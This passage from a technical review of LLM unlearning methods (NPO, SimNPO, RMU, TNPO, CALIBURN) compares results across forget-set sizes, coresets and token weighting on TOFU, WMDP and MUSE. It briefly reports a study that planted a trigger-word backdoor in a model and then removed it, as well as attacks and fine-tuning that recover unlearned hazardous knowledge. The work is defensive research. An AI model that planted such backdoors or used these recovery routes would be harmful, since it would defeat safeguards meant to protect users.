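Zhang and colleagues also enlarged the forget set to 20%, 30% and 50% of TOFU. NPO with a retain loss was the only method whose forget quality exceeded 0.05 at 20% and 30%. At 50% it dropped to about 0.001, a gap of roughly 0.16, but the method still did much better than the others.

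They then tuned the weight of the retain loss and chose 5 for Forget50 and 12 for Forget90. With these weights, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55 on both tasks. A forget quality of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 0.11, so the new weight must have narrowed the gap on Forget50 by at least about a third.

Such large weights can work because, with AdamW, a higher retain weight mainly reduces NPO's share of each step without making the steps much bigger. On Forget10, a retain weight of 5 gave worse forget quality than a weight of 2. The best weight therefore seems to rise with the size of the forget set, and a weight tuned on a small set may be too low for a large one.

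The utility scores at 50% and 90% are weaker evidence of retention because the model trains on each retain pair more often. Over 10 epochs, it sees each pair about ten times on Forget50 and about once on Forget10.

Zhang and colleagues report retuned runs only for NPO. With retuning, NPO can pass the test at 50% and 90%, but other losses might also have improved with a better retain weight.

### DPO-style losses

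DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer does badly even on small forget sets. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no version of DPO reached 0.05 on Forget05 or Forget10, with or without a retain loss.

Lizzo and Heck tested a method that they call preference optimization and credit to the DPO work. Its forget quality fell from 0.014 on Forget01 to 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on Forget05 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ on Forget10, but the gaps barely changed, at 0.35, 0.335 and 0.35. The original model's gaps were between 0.40 and 0.425, so the method achieved little even with only two authors to forget.

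Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simply trained the model on refusals. Forget quality fell from 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ on Forget05 to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ on Forget10, while the gap stayed at 0.32. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that DPO's gap even narrowed between Forget01 and Forget05.

A likely reason is that the truth ratio depends only on which answer the model assigns a higher probability, and a model can learn to refuse a question without changing that.

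### Reports of a sharp loss of utility

In their survey, Lizzo and Heck write that NPO's utility "sharply deteriorates" as the forget set grows. Their cross-lingual study has these figures for Llama 3:

| Method | Utility, 1% | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% | Gap, 1% | Gap, 5% | Gap, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.425 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
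| GradDiff | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.43 |

NPO's utility halved as the forget set grew from 1% to 5% of the data, then stayed level. GradDiff kept almost twice as much utility on Forget10 as on Forget05, although Lizzo and Heck say that difficulty increases steadily with set size. The table has one value per task and no measure of variation between runs, so unstable training could account for some of these differences.

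The two works also report conflicting results for NPO's forget quality. According to the survey, NPO passed a threshold of 0.1 at every set size, but the cross-lingual study gives 0.029 on Forget10. Both describe forget quality as a comparison with the original model, which must be a mistake, because the original model would then match itself perfectly and score 1.

The choice of Llama 3 does not explain the loss of utility. Lizzo and Heck ran NPO on Forget10 with Llama 3, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Aya-23, and it preserved only 22% to 37% of the original utility. With Llama 2, utility fell from 0.57 to 0.21, while in Fan and colleagues' test of a Llama 2 model it fell by only 0.07. Forgetting was about equally good in both cases, with gaps of 0.09 and 0.08.

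The training settings are a more likely cause. Lizzo and Heck do not report the number of epochs, the learning rate, how they tuned NPO, or whether they used a retain loss. Leaving out the retain loss would fit the pattern best, since Zhang and colleagues found that this loss mattered more as the forget set grew.

### The same model and loss with a different result

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, report almost the reverse. In their tests, utility slipped a little while forget quality collapsed. They ran NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model:

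| Model and loss | Forget quality at 1%, 5%, 10% | Gap at 1%, 5%, 10% | Utility at 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, NPO alone | 0.77, 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.15, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.56, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Llama 2, NPO with retain loss | 0.77, 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.15, 0.225, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.59, 0.56 |
| Phi-1.5, NPO alone | 0.92, 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.42 |
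| Phi-1.5, NPO with retain loss | 0.92, 0.088, 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.125, 0.125, 0.19 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.42 |

Some of this collapse is again due to the number of questions. For Phi-1.5 with a retain loss, the gap was 0.125 on both Forget01 and Forget05, but forget quality fell from 0.92 to 0.088. For Llama 2 without a retain loss, forget quality fell a hundredfold from Forget05 to Forget10, even though the gap narrowed slightly.

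A real decline remains, because three of the four gaps grew considerably between 1% and 5%, and the fourth grew between 5% and 10%. But set size cannot fully explain it. Fan and colleagues also combined NPO with a retain loss on the same Llama 2 model, and their gap on Forget10 was only 0.08 instead of 0.27, with almost the same utility (0.55 compared with 0.56).

The models' answers suggest that Liu and colleagues' run forgot too little. Its answers to the forget questions had a word overlap of 0.45 with the correct ones, compared with 0.40 for the retrained model. In Fan and colleagues' run, the overlap was only 0.22. (Their table labels this column as one minus the overlap, but it gives 0.00 for GA, whose output is gibberish, so the entries for unlearned models must be the overlap itself.)

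Liu and colleagues used these runs as baselines for their own method, EGUP, which adjusts how strongly the model is pushed to forget each example and penalizes excessive forgetting. When they added EGUP to NPO and the retain loss, Llama 2 reached a forget quality of 0.34 and a utility of 0.63 on Forget10, so a forget set of this size does not always cause a collapse.

### Which settings differ

The studies handled training length and tuning differently:

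| Runs | Updates | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 1% to 50% | Grow with the set, from about 12 to 625 | Same learning rate and epochs for every size |
| Zhang and colleagues, retuned 50% and 90% | About 625 and 1,125 | Retain weight chosen for each size |
| Fan and colleagues, NPO, 5% and 10% | Up to about 125 for each | $\beta$ and retain weight searched for each size |
| Fan and colleagues, SimNPO, 5% and 10% | About 62 and 125 | $\beta$, $\gamma$ and retain weight searched for each size |
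| Lizzo and Heck, 1% to 10% | Not reported | Not reported |

Liu and colleagues do not report update counts or tuning details with their results, so their table cannot separate the effect of set size from that of training length.

Keeping the settings fixed tests whether a recipe that works on a small forget set also works on a large one. If it doesn't, the cause may be the loss, the extra updates, or a retain weight that is now too low. For example, Zhang and colleagues' runs at 50% failed under the usual settings but succeeded with a higher retain weight.

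Tuning the settings separately for each forget-set size gives the method a better chance on every task, but the results then depend on how widely the researchers searched. Separate tuning also hides how sensitive the loss is to its settings, which matters to anyone who has no retrained model to tune against. None of these studies trained NPO on all three TOFU forget sets with the same number of updates and fresh tuning for each, so none isolates the effect of the number of examples.

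### Results without the p-value

Word overlap gives a more direct view of whether forgetting is selective, and its average does not systematically fall as the number of questions grows. A selective method should leave a large difference between the overlap on retain questions and the overlap on forget questions. For Llama 2, the published scores give these differences:

| Run | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
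| Retrained model, Liu and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| NPO alone, Liu and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retain loss, Liu and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| NPO with retain loss, Fan and colleagues | – | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO with retain loss, Fan and colleagues | – | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In Liu and colleagues' runs, selectivity almost disappeared on Forget10, where the model answered questions about the authors it should remember hardly better than those about the authors it should forget. Phi-1.5 with a retain loss showed the same trend, with the gap between the two groups of questions falling from 0.23 to 0.04 and then 0.02 as the forget set grew. Much of this damage did not show up in model utility. For Llama 2 with a retain loss, overlap on the retain questions fell from 0.77 to 0.48 between Forget01 and Forget10, while utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.56.

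Fan and colleagues tuned their models separately for each forget set size and saw no such loss of selectivity between Forget05 and Forget10. Their NPO model was about equally selective on both, and their SimNPO model was more selective on Forget10. They report no results for Forget01, where Liu and colleagues' models were still fairly selective.

Liu and colleagues also saw forgetting spread to examples they had not yet used. While they trained on other forget examples, the loss on these unused examples rose steadily, and the model's internal representations of them drifted. This kind of overlap between examples makes larger forget sets more damaging, and the theorem on GA and NPO excludes it.

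Yüce and colleagues ran each experiment once and counted the questions a model still answered. NPO did worse relative to SimNPO on Forget10 only in the larger of two Llama models.

Yüce and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect larger forget sets to be harder to unlearn. For any set of tokens to be forgotten, they define retain conflict as the smallest total excess loss that any model could achieve. This total adds how far the retain loss is above its minimum to how far each forget token's loss is above its lowest possible value. Adding tokens can never reduce retain conflict, because each new term is zero or positive.

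The argument relies on a fixed retain set and a sum of the forget losses. TOFU instead moves examples from the retain set to the forget set, and NPO averages its loss over the forget examples. A larger forget set can therefore have a higher total loss even if the loss per example stays the same or falls.

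## Experiments that shrink the forget set

Scores on TOFU mostly fall as the forget set grows, but on some other benchmarks a small part of the forget set is enough for unlearning. Pal and colleagues kept the test questions unchanged, cut the forget set to a random 10%, 5% or 1%, and often got about the same result as with the whole set. They call this the coreset effect. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can replace the whole.

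### Random subsets of hazardous texts

For WMDP, Pal and colleagues used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, to compare NPO with representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal representations of the forget texts towards a random vector. The "full" forget set for each field was the first 600 articles from a collection of about 25,000 on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

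Their measure of unlearning effectiveness is 100 minus the accuracy on WMDP's questions, so random guessing scores 75. The biosecurity results, with averages over five random draws for the subsets, were:

| Forget set | NPO, effectiveness | NPO, MMLU | RMU, effectiveness | RMU, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.35 | 58.48 | 35.35 | 58.48 |
| 600 texts (100%) | 74.11 | 52.20 | 69.46 | 57.48 |
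| 60 texts (10%) | 74.50 | 50.69 | 72.43 | 56.66 |
| 30 texts (5%) | 72.47 | 54.12 | 72.03 | 56.69 |

With 30 texts, NPO scored 1.6 points below its full-set result, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between draws. On cybersecurity, its average was within about a point of the full-set result, but the standard deviation rose to 4.2, so the choice of texts mattered more there. RMU still worked with six texts, while NPO needed about 30.

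Small subsets need many more epochs. NPO ran for 0.93 epochs on the full set, 9.33 on 60 texts, 18.67 on 30 and 93.33 on six. With four texts per update, each run comes to 140 updates. RMU's epochs rose in the same proportion, from 1 to 100. The experiment therefore reduces the number of different texts while keeping the amount of training the same, so a coreset saves work in collecting data but doesn't reduce compute.

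### News articles and privacy

The effect is weaker on MUSE, which also tests whether the model still shows traces of particular texts. For the Harry Potter books, NPO reduced verbatim memorization to zero with the full set and with both subsets. The News results were more mixed:

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
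| Original | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| NPO, full set | 0.00 | 47.96 | 107.40 | 37.86 |
| NPO, 10% | 20.54 | 42.30 | −99.58 | 38.54 |
| NPO, 5% | 7.36 | 34.28 | −76.38 | 32.75 |

When NPO used only 10% of the articles, verbatim memorization nearly matched the retrained model's, but privacy leakage was no better than before unlearning, so an outsider could still tell that the articles had been in the training data. This is plausible because NPO never used the other 90%.

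On News, NPO trained for 10 epochs on the full forget set, 5 on the 10% subset and 12 on the 5% subset, so the subsets got only about 5% and 6% as many updates as the full set. RMU is the better comparison because its number of updates matched across the sets. Its privacy leakage was 1.80 with the full set, −38.87 with 10% and −16.42 with 5%, so the subsets left more traces even with equal training. A random subset can stand in for a body of hazardous knowledge, but these results are poor evidence that it can stand in for a list of articles someone wants deleted.

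### Does it help to choose the subset carefully?

Pal and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing the texts. GraNd picks those with the largest gradients, Moderate picks typical members of clusters, and Min-K% Prob picks those the model seems to have memorized best. Most differences from random selection were within the variation between random draws. The ranking was also unstable. With NPO on biosecurity, GraNd had the highest effectiveness of all four methods at 5% (75.19) and the lowest at 10% (71.54). GraNd also has to track gradients over 10 epochs of unlearning, which cancels much of the benefit of a smaller set.

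At 5%, the three methods preserved more general knowledge than random selection, with MMLU scores between 55.67 and 56.55 compared with 54.12. These scores are averages of only two trials, and the advantage at 10% was smaller.

Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, found a similar pattern when they had to select the forget set from a mixed corpus. They started with 10 known Harry Potter passages or 20 biosecurity questions and searched for similar examples among thousands of unrelated ones until they had 100 or 200. Each selection method also chose its own retain set. Every unlearning run lasted 200 steps.

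Forget quality, here a measure of how little the model's answers resemble the originals, differed by at most 0.012 between selection methods, ranging from 0.950 to 0.962 for SimNPO and from 0.977 to 0.982 for NPO. Yet the methods had found very different examples. In one case, a method retrieved only 14 of the 90 remaining Harry Potter passages, so about three-quarters of its forget set was irrelevant text.

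However, the scores were so close to the maximum that they could hardly show a difference. This measure also gives a high score to a broken model, since gibberish doesn't resemble the original answers either. Utility varied more. With a Llama model, it ranged from 0.460 to 0.525 for SimNPO and from 0.365 to 0.490 for NPO. Part of this variation came from the retain sets. When Bushipaka and colleagues swapped only the forget set in a SimNPO test, utility changed by 0.02 on biosecurity and 0.03 on Harry Potter.

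### Forget sets of 10 to 80 examples

Extra examples can still help when they all show the same behaviour. In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) used 799 poisoned examples to train a model to answer with science fiction whenever a prompt contained a trigger such as "aloha". They then tried to remove this behaviour with 10, 20, 40 or 80 of those examples, keeping the retain set at 120 examples and all other settings the same.

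After gradient ascent on 10 examples, the model still gave the planted kind of answer to 39% of triggered prompts. With 20, 40 and 80 examples, this fell to 31%, 25% and 19%. Performance on normal prompts hardly changed. A version that gave each example its own weight did better at every size, by the largest margin with 10 examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test NPO in this experiment, but their result suggests that a few examples may not always be enough, even for a single behaviour.

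### Unlearning with keywords alone

To find out why small subsets work, Pal and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease in the biosecurity subsets. They kept only the marked words, in their original order, and ran RMU on them for 300 epochs. This produced most of the effect of using the complete texts. When asked to continue a passage from the forget set, the unlearned model wrote nonsense.

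A random 5% of the texts contained about 14% of the keywords in the full set, so keywords repeat across texts and a small sample covers a disproportionately large share of the subject. Pal and colleagues conclude that a small number of important words may cause most of the unlearning.

RMU may suit such word lists better than NPO does, because it acts on the internal representation of each token and doesn't depend on the text being a likely response. SimNPO could do badly on them because a list of technical terms without grammar has low token probabilities, and SimNPO gives such text little weight from the start.

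### Robustness after unlearning on a subset

In most respects, models unlearned on a subset resembled those unlearned on the full set. Pal and colleagues averaged the weights of the two in different proportions and found that effectiveness stayed almost constant, which suggests that training had led to similar solutions. Attacks with optimized prompts were about equally successful against both. They reduced RMU's effectiveness on biosecurity by 21.75 points after unlearning on the full set and by 20.74 points after unlearning on 5% of it.

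The difference appeared when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on 600 examples of school mathematics or news, neither of which teaches anything about biological weapons. All the models recovered some of the hazardous knowledge. In some cases, most clearly when biosecurity unlearning was followed by fine-tuning on mathematics, the models unlearned on subsets recovered more of it, and faster, than those unlearned on the full forget set.

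Pal and colleagues suggest that the new training outweighs the unlearning when it uses more examples than the coreset contained. But every model received the same amount of unlearning training, 140 updates, regardless of the subset's size. Another possibility is that repeating a few texts suppresses the knowledge more narrowly, and that unrelated training disturbs this narrower suppression more easily.

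### When the request is a song or a book

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study requests that come without a forget set in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* When someone asks that a model stop reproducing a song, for example, the developer must decide which text to train on. Lyrics spread widely, and fragments of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. The song's words also turn up in a Python file and a food review.

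Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The test gives a model 100 characters of a work and checks whether the next 100 have a probability of at least 0.1%. For most models, a request covers 50 works, and unlearning should suppress these without affecting others. With SimNPO and averages over six models, the results were:

| Source of the forget set | Passages in the forget set | Requested text suppressed | Other works suppressed |
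|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 2,432–3,028 | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search, data from a later training stage | 4,839–6,381 | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact-match search, data from a later training stage | 4,442–6,187 | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The requested works themselves | 8,084–67,323 | 99.4% | 86.3% |

Every run lasted one epoch, so a larger forget set also meant more updates. The second keyword search returned about twice as many passages as the first, but average suppression did not improve. For one small model, the requested works supplied 1.7 times as many passages as the second search, and suppression rose from 1.5% to 100%. The extra updates alone are unlikely to explain this increase, so the content of the passages probably mattered too.

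Training on the works themselves is not a practical solution, because Jha and colleagues trained on the same passages they later tested. This training also suppressed most of the works that nobody had asked to remove. Song lyrics share phrases and patterns, so the overlap that lets one text replace another in training can also lead to the suppression of lyrics that should be kept.

The weak results of the searches also depend on the unlearning method. On three of the models, the passages from the first keyword search gave 10.5% suppression with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. But UNDIAL ran for two epochs instead of one and had eight times the forget weight, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the text from other works.

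Larger forget requests were sometimes easier to carry out. When Jha and colleagues doubled the request from 50 to 100 works, suppression with SimNPO and exact-match search rose from 19.4% to 49.0% in a Llama model and from 2.8% to 4.4% in a Qwen model. More works supply more passages, so training for a fixed number of epochs includes more updates.

### The same number of examples, chosen differently

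*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the choice of examples from their number. It addresses the problem that a model can infer a forgotten fact from related ones. For example, a model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that both are Arthur's children.

In one experiment, researchers selected 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books and searched for supporting facts from which a 27-billion-parameter model could infer them. They then added a small selection of the supporting facts to the targets, enough to break every chain of inference they had found, which gave 236 examples. For comparison, they also expanded the set of target facts to 236 examples, and trained on both sets for five epochs.

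In the table, effectiveness measures how much unlearning weakened the chains of supporting facts, with a maximum of 1. Local consistency is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers the same way as before unlearning.

| Forget set | NPO, effectiveness | NPO, local consistency | SimNPO, effectiveness | SimNPO, local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 target facts | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.806 | 0.854 |
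| Targets only, expanded to 236 | 0.893 | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts, 236 | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.780 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found, 616 | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.946 | 0.652 |

At 236 examples, choosing supporting facts raised effectiveness by 0.033 for NPO and 0.036 for SimNPO. Expanding the target set had already raised it by 0.099 and 0.063, so most of the improvement over the 100-target set came from more examples and the additional updates they brought. For NPO, choosing supporting facts also reduced local knowledge far more than the expansion did. It had the largest effect on effectiveness for NPO with a retain loss, raising it from 0.716 to 0.883.

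The effectiveness score favours the selected set, because it measures confidence in supporting facts and only that set was chosen to include them. This measure is reasonable if the aim is to prevent inference, but the figures do not show that the model forgets the targets themselves any better.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of targets. SimNPO's effectiveness fell from 0.9962 with 50 targets to 0.4852 with 200, even though the larger set received more updates. However, they ranked the targets by how many chains of inference supported them and added the lower-ranked ones last. They note that their search may have covered the lower-ranked targets less well, so the larger set may also have been harder.

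### Why less can be enough and more can be harder

Pal and colleagues attribute the coreset effect to redundancy. They suspect that the examples in current forget sets are correlated and that the effect would shrink considerably if the examples were independent and identically distributed. But the effect depends on whether unlearning one example also makes the model forget the others, which can happen even when the examples are statistically independent. For instance, virology papers drawn independently would still share most of their vocabulary.

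On TOFU, it mostly doesn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, trained a model on 10 facts about each of 20 invented authors and then used gradient ascent on five of the 10. In a second run, they added five facts per author that the model had never learned. After 60 steps, the average probabilities of the correct answers were:

| Questions | Before unlearning | Five known facts per author | Five known and five unknown facts |
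|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted facts, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the omitted facts ended up only slightly less probable than facts about authors the model was meant to remember. Kim and colleagues conclude that general damage to the model made the omitted facts less probable, and that forgetting did not spread to the rest of an author's biography. Unlearning half of the facts did not remove the other half, whereas 5% of the hazardous texts were enough to replace the full set of 600. The forgetting of unused examples that Liu and colleagues observed may also have been general damage.

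The second run shows that a larger forget set can do harm without extra updates. Adding unknown facts lowered the probability of retained answers from 0.658 to 0.412 and did little to help the model forget the requested facts. NPO may have the same problem, because its initial weight is no lower for facts the model never knew. SimNPO's initial weight is lower for those facts, so the problem should be smaller.

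The earlier sketch, which splits each example's gradient into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_i$, explains both patterns. With learning rate $\eta$, $T$ updates of gradient ascent on $k$ examples move the model by roughly

$$\eta T\Big(c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\Big)$$

The shared part depends on the number of updates, not the number of examples. On WMDP, much of the knowledge to be removed lies in this shared part, so 30 texts can be as effective as 600 if training takes the same number of steps. The texts may not need to be original documents. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) proposes having a language model write textbook-style forget sets for a whole field.

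On TOFU, the facts to be removed lie mainly in the individual parts, so forgetting ten times as many authors means removing ten times as many separate facts. Training for the same number of epochs then takes more updates, which do more damage to the retained answers through the shared part. If the number of updates is kept the same instead, each fact gets only a tenth of the training.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), which also tests linked facts, reports a similar decline in utility, which was fairly stable between 50 and 100 forget examples and fell more with larger sets. Most of its methods ran for a fixed 10 epochs, so the larger sets again had more updates.

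The sketch also suggests why NPO needs more texts than RMU. With six texts, NPO trains on each one about 93 times, and its gradient weight falls as those texts become improbable. Training may then slow before the model has lost the knowledge they share with the other 594. RMU pushes every token towards the same random vector, so its progress on a few texts may carry over more easily to the rest.

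A direct test would use NPO to train a model on 20 of Forget10's 400 question-answer pairs, with as many updates as a run on all 400, and score the omitted pairs separately. If the explanation is right, the omitted answers should become no less probable than answers about the retained authors.

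## Remedies that weight tokens instead of whole responses

SimNPO's length normalization evens out the influence of short and long answers, but it divides each answer's influence equally among its tokens. A name that carries the whole fact gets the same share as "the" or "of", and that share shrinks as the answer contains more filler. Several newer methods weight each token separately. Some base the weight on how probable the token still is, and others try to identify the tokens that carry the fact.

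### One fact in a 20-token answer

Suppose two tokens of a 20-token answer carry the fact, the other 18 are filler, and the original model assigns all 20 a probability near 1. (These figures were calculated for this report.) At the start of unlearning, NPO gives the gradient of each token's log-probability a coefficient of 1, so the two fact tokens get 10% of the total of 20. SimNPO divides every coefficient by 20, which reduces the total to 1 but leaves the fact tokens with the same 10%.

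The gradient weight is just as coarse, because it depends only on the sum or average over the answer. The table shows this weight in two cases. In the first, every filler token has lost 1 in log-probability and the fact tokens are unchanged. In the second, both fact tokens have lost 5, leaving their probabilities below 1%, and the filler is unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$ for NPO and $\beta = 2$ for SimNPO, the two losses slow down at the same rate at this length. The last row shows NPO with each fact token scored 0.9 and each filler token 0.05, scaled up to a total of 20.

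| Loss | Fact's share of the push | Weight when only filler is suppressed | Weight when only the fact is suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO (sum) | 10% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| SimNPO (average) | 10% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| NPO with token weights | 67% | 0.68 | 0.003 |

NPO and SimNPO slow down sharply after suppressing only filler, but continue updating the model at about half strength after the fact is gone. Weighting tokens reverses this pattern, so unlearning stays strong when only filler has been suppressed and slows sharply once the fact is gone.

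Normalization can even weaken the unlearning of a fact when the answer containing it is longer. If the same two fact tokens appear in a 5-token answer, SimNPO starts with a coefficient of 0.2 for each of them, compared with 0.05 in the 20-token answer. NPO starts with 1 in both. Because SimNPO gives the two answers equal total influence, it initially pushes against the fact only a quarter as strongly in the longer one.

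### Weights that follow each token's probability

Wang and colleagues introduced token-wise NPO (TNPO) in their gradient study after examining how NPO weights forget examples. For each example, they used gradients to estimate how much a GA step would contribute to forgetting and how much it would harm performance on the retain data. NPO tended to give more weight to examples that did little harm, but many of these also contributed little to forgetting, and some very harmful examples still got weights between 0.4 and 0.6. They suspected that the formula was sound but that one weight per answer was too coarse.

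TNPO applies the same formula to each token. If $p_t$ is the current probability of token $t$ and $p_t^{ref}$ is its probability under the reference model, the token's weight is

$$w_t = \frac{2\,p_t^{\beta}}{p_t^{\beta} + (p_t^{ref})^{\beta}}$$

Under TNPO, a token's weight falls only when that token has become less probable. In the 20-token example with $\beta = 4$, one of the values Wang and colleagues used, each suppressed filler token's weight drops to 0.04 while the intact fact keeps a weight of 1. The fact's share of the total weight rises from 10% to about three-quarters. But if the fact is suppressed first, all 18 filler tokens still have a weight of 1 and TNPO goes on to suppress them, so it improves on NPO only when the filler is suppressed first.

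Wang and colleagues also tested weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which uses $p_t^{\alpha}$ as the weight and needs no reference model, and a combination of WGA and TNPO. They compared all of these with NPO on TOFU, with a retain term in every run. They measured extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it. For Llama 2, the results were:

| Task | NPO, forget set | TNPO, forget set | NPO, retain set | TNPO, retain set |
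|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

TNPO forgot more and retained more than NPO at every forget-set size, and its advantage on the retain set was much larger when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data than when it was 1%. However, NPO ran with a $\beta$ of 0.5, well above the range of 0.05 to 0.2 that Fan and colleagues searched, and the comparison did not include SimNPO.

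TNPO did less well on forget quality. On the 5% task, its p-value was about $10^{-32}$, the same as before unlearning, compared with $10^{-10}$ for NPO. These p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.6 and 0.34 from the retrained model. TNPO had probably forgotten too much, since its extraction strength on the forget set was close to zero. Wang and colleagues recommend WGA as the default because it generally performed well and has only one setting to tune.

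They also coloured the tokens of some answers by weight and found the pattern hard to interpret. In a sentence about an author who won the "illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO gave low weights to "ill" and "Ir" and a relatively high one to "his". They could not tell whether this was a flaw. The low weight on "Ir", at least, may be harmless. Under the formula, every token starts with a weight of 1 and its weight falls as it loses probability, which is what should happen when a model unlearns the name of the prize.

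### CALIBURN

*CALIBURN*, which criticizes NPO and SimNPO for applying one weight to a whole sequence, replaces the reference probability with one minus the token's own current probability. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\beta\,\frac{p_t^{\beta}}{p_t^{\beta}+(1-p_t)^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t\right]$$

With $\beta = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets 81 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.1. Most of the push therefore goes to tokens that the model still predicts with high probability, and it fades as their probability falls. But a model that has memorized an entire answer gives the filler high probability too, so the fact in the 20-token example again starts with 10% of the push. The factor $1/|y|$ also keeps SimNPO's imbalance between the 5-token and the 20-token answer.

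The main experiments used WMDP and the Harry Potter books, without any retain data. For the forget topic, lower scores are better:

| Task and model | Measure | Original | NPO | SimNPO | CALIBURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Zephyr | Forget topic | 63.7 | 62.7 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| | MMLU | 58.1 | 56.9 | 47.4 | 51.4 |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr | Forget topic | 44.0 | 36.9 | 34.2 | 28.7 |
| | MMLU | 58.1 | 55.3 | 54.3 | 53.0 |
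| Harry Potter, Llama 3.2 | Forget topic | 40.0 | 25.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| | MMLU | 60.5 | 54.8 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen 2.5 | Forget topic | 46.3 | 22.9 | 25.2 | 0.8 |
| | MMLU | 71.8 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 66.6 |

CALIBURN beat SimNPO on both forgetting and general knowledge only with Llama. On biosecurity, it removed about as much of the target knowledge and preserved 4 more points of general knowledge. On cybersecurity and with Qwen, it removed more of the target knowledge but also more general knowledge. NPO's biosecurity result looks unusually weak, because Fan and colleagues brought accuracy down to 26% with the same loss, though they used a retain term.

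An ablation tests the token-level weighting more directly. The forget set was 132 question-answer pairs about Harry Potter, each about 30 tokens long. The full method reduced the knowledge score from 40.0 to 0.7. Restoring the reference model in place of $1-p_t$ gave a score of 21.2, and using a single weight for the whole answer gave 35.0. MMLU stayed between 59 and 61 in all three runs. Tuning might explain part of the large 34-point gap between the full method and the single-weight version, because a loss with one weight per answer can need different settings.

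*CALIBURN* also reports the change in probability of 14 hand-picked Harry Potter tokens and 15 ordinary ones. On average, CALIBURN lowered the probability of the Harry Potter tokens by 57% and of the ordinary ones by 10%, compared with 23% and 7% for NPO. It was therefore more selective than NPO, but it also did slightly more damage to ordinary words. Some important names kept most of their probability, such as "Azkaban", whose first token lost only 16%, compared with 51% under NPO.

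*CALIBURN* does not compare its method with NPO or SimNPO on TOFU. The method passed the forget-quality threshold on the 1% task but not on the 5% and 10% tasks.

### Is a confident token an important one?

Yüce and colleagues tested whether different weights pick out the tokens that state the fact in each TOFU answer. Using labels from the work on targeted preference optimization (TPO), they calculated how often each method ranks a fact token above another token from the same answer. WGA's confidence weight scored 33, below the 50 expected from random ranking, because it rises with a token's probability and filler is the easiest part of a sentence to predict. CALIBURN's weight also rises with probability, so for any given model it would rank tokens in the same order as WGA's.

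Yet WGA unlearned better than five methods that ranked tokens more accurately. Yüce and colleagues measure unlearning quality as the percentage reduction in forget-set performance minus the percentage loss in retain-set performance. On Forget10 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, WGA scored 41.5, and the five others scored between 27.2 and 39.7. Four of the five applied their weights to plain gradient ascent, which keeps lowering the probability of tokens that the model has already forgotten. WGA weights each token by the model's confidence in it, so its updates shrink as the token is forgotten, even though confidence is a poor guide to which tokens contain the fact.

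Even knowing exactly where the fact appears does not help much unless the push to forget it fades. With the true labels as weights, plain gradient ascent scored 39.5, while combining the same labels with WGA's fading push scored 86.2.

### Finding the fact with masks and entropy

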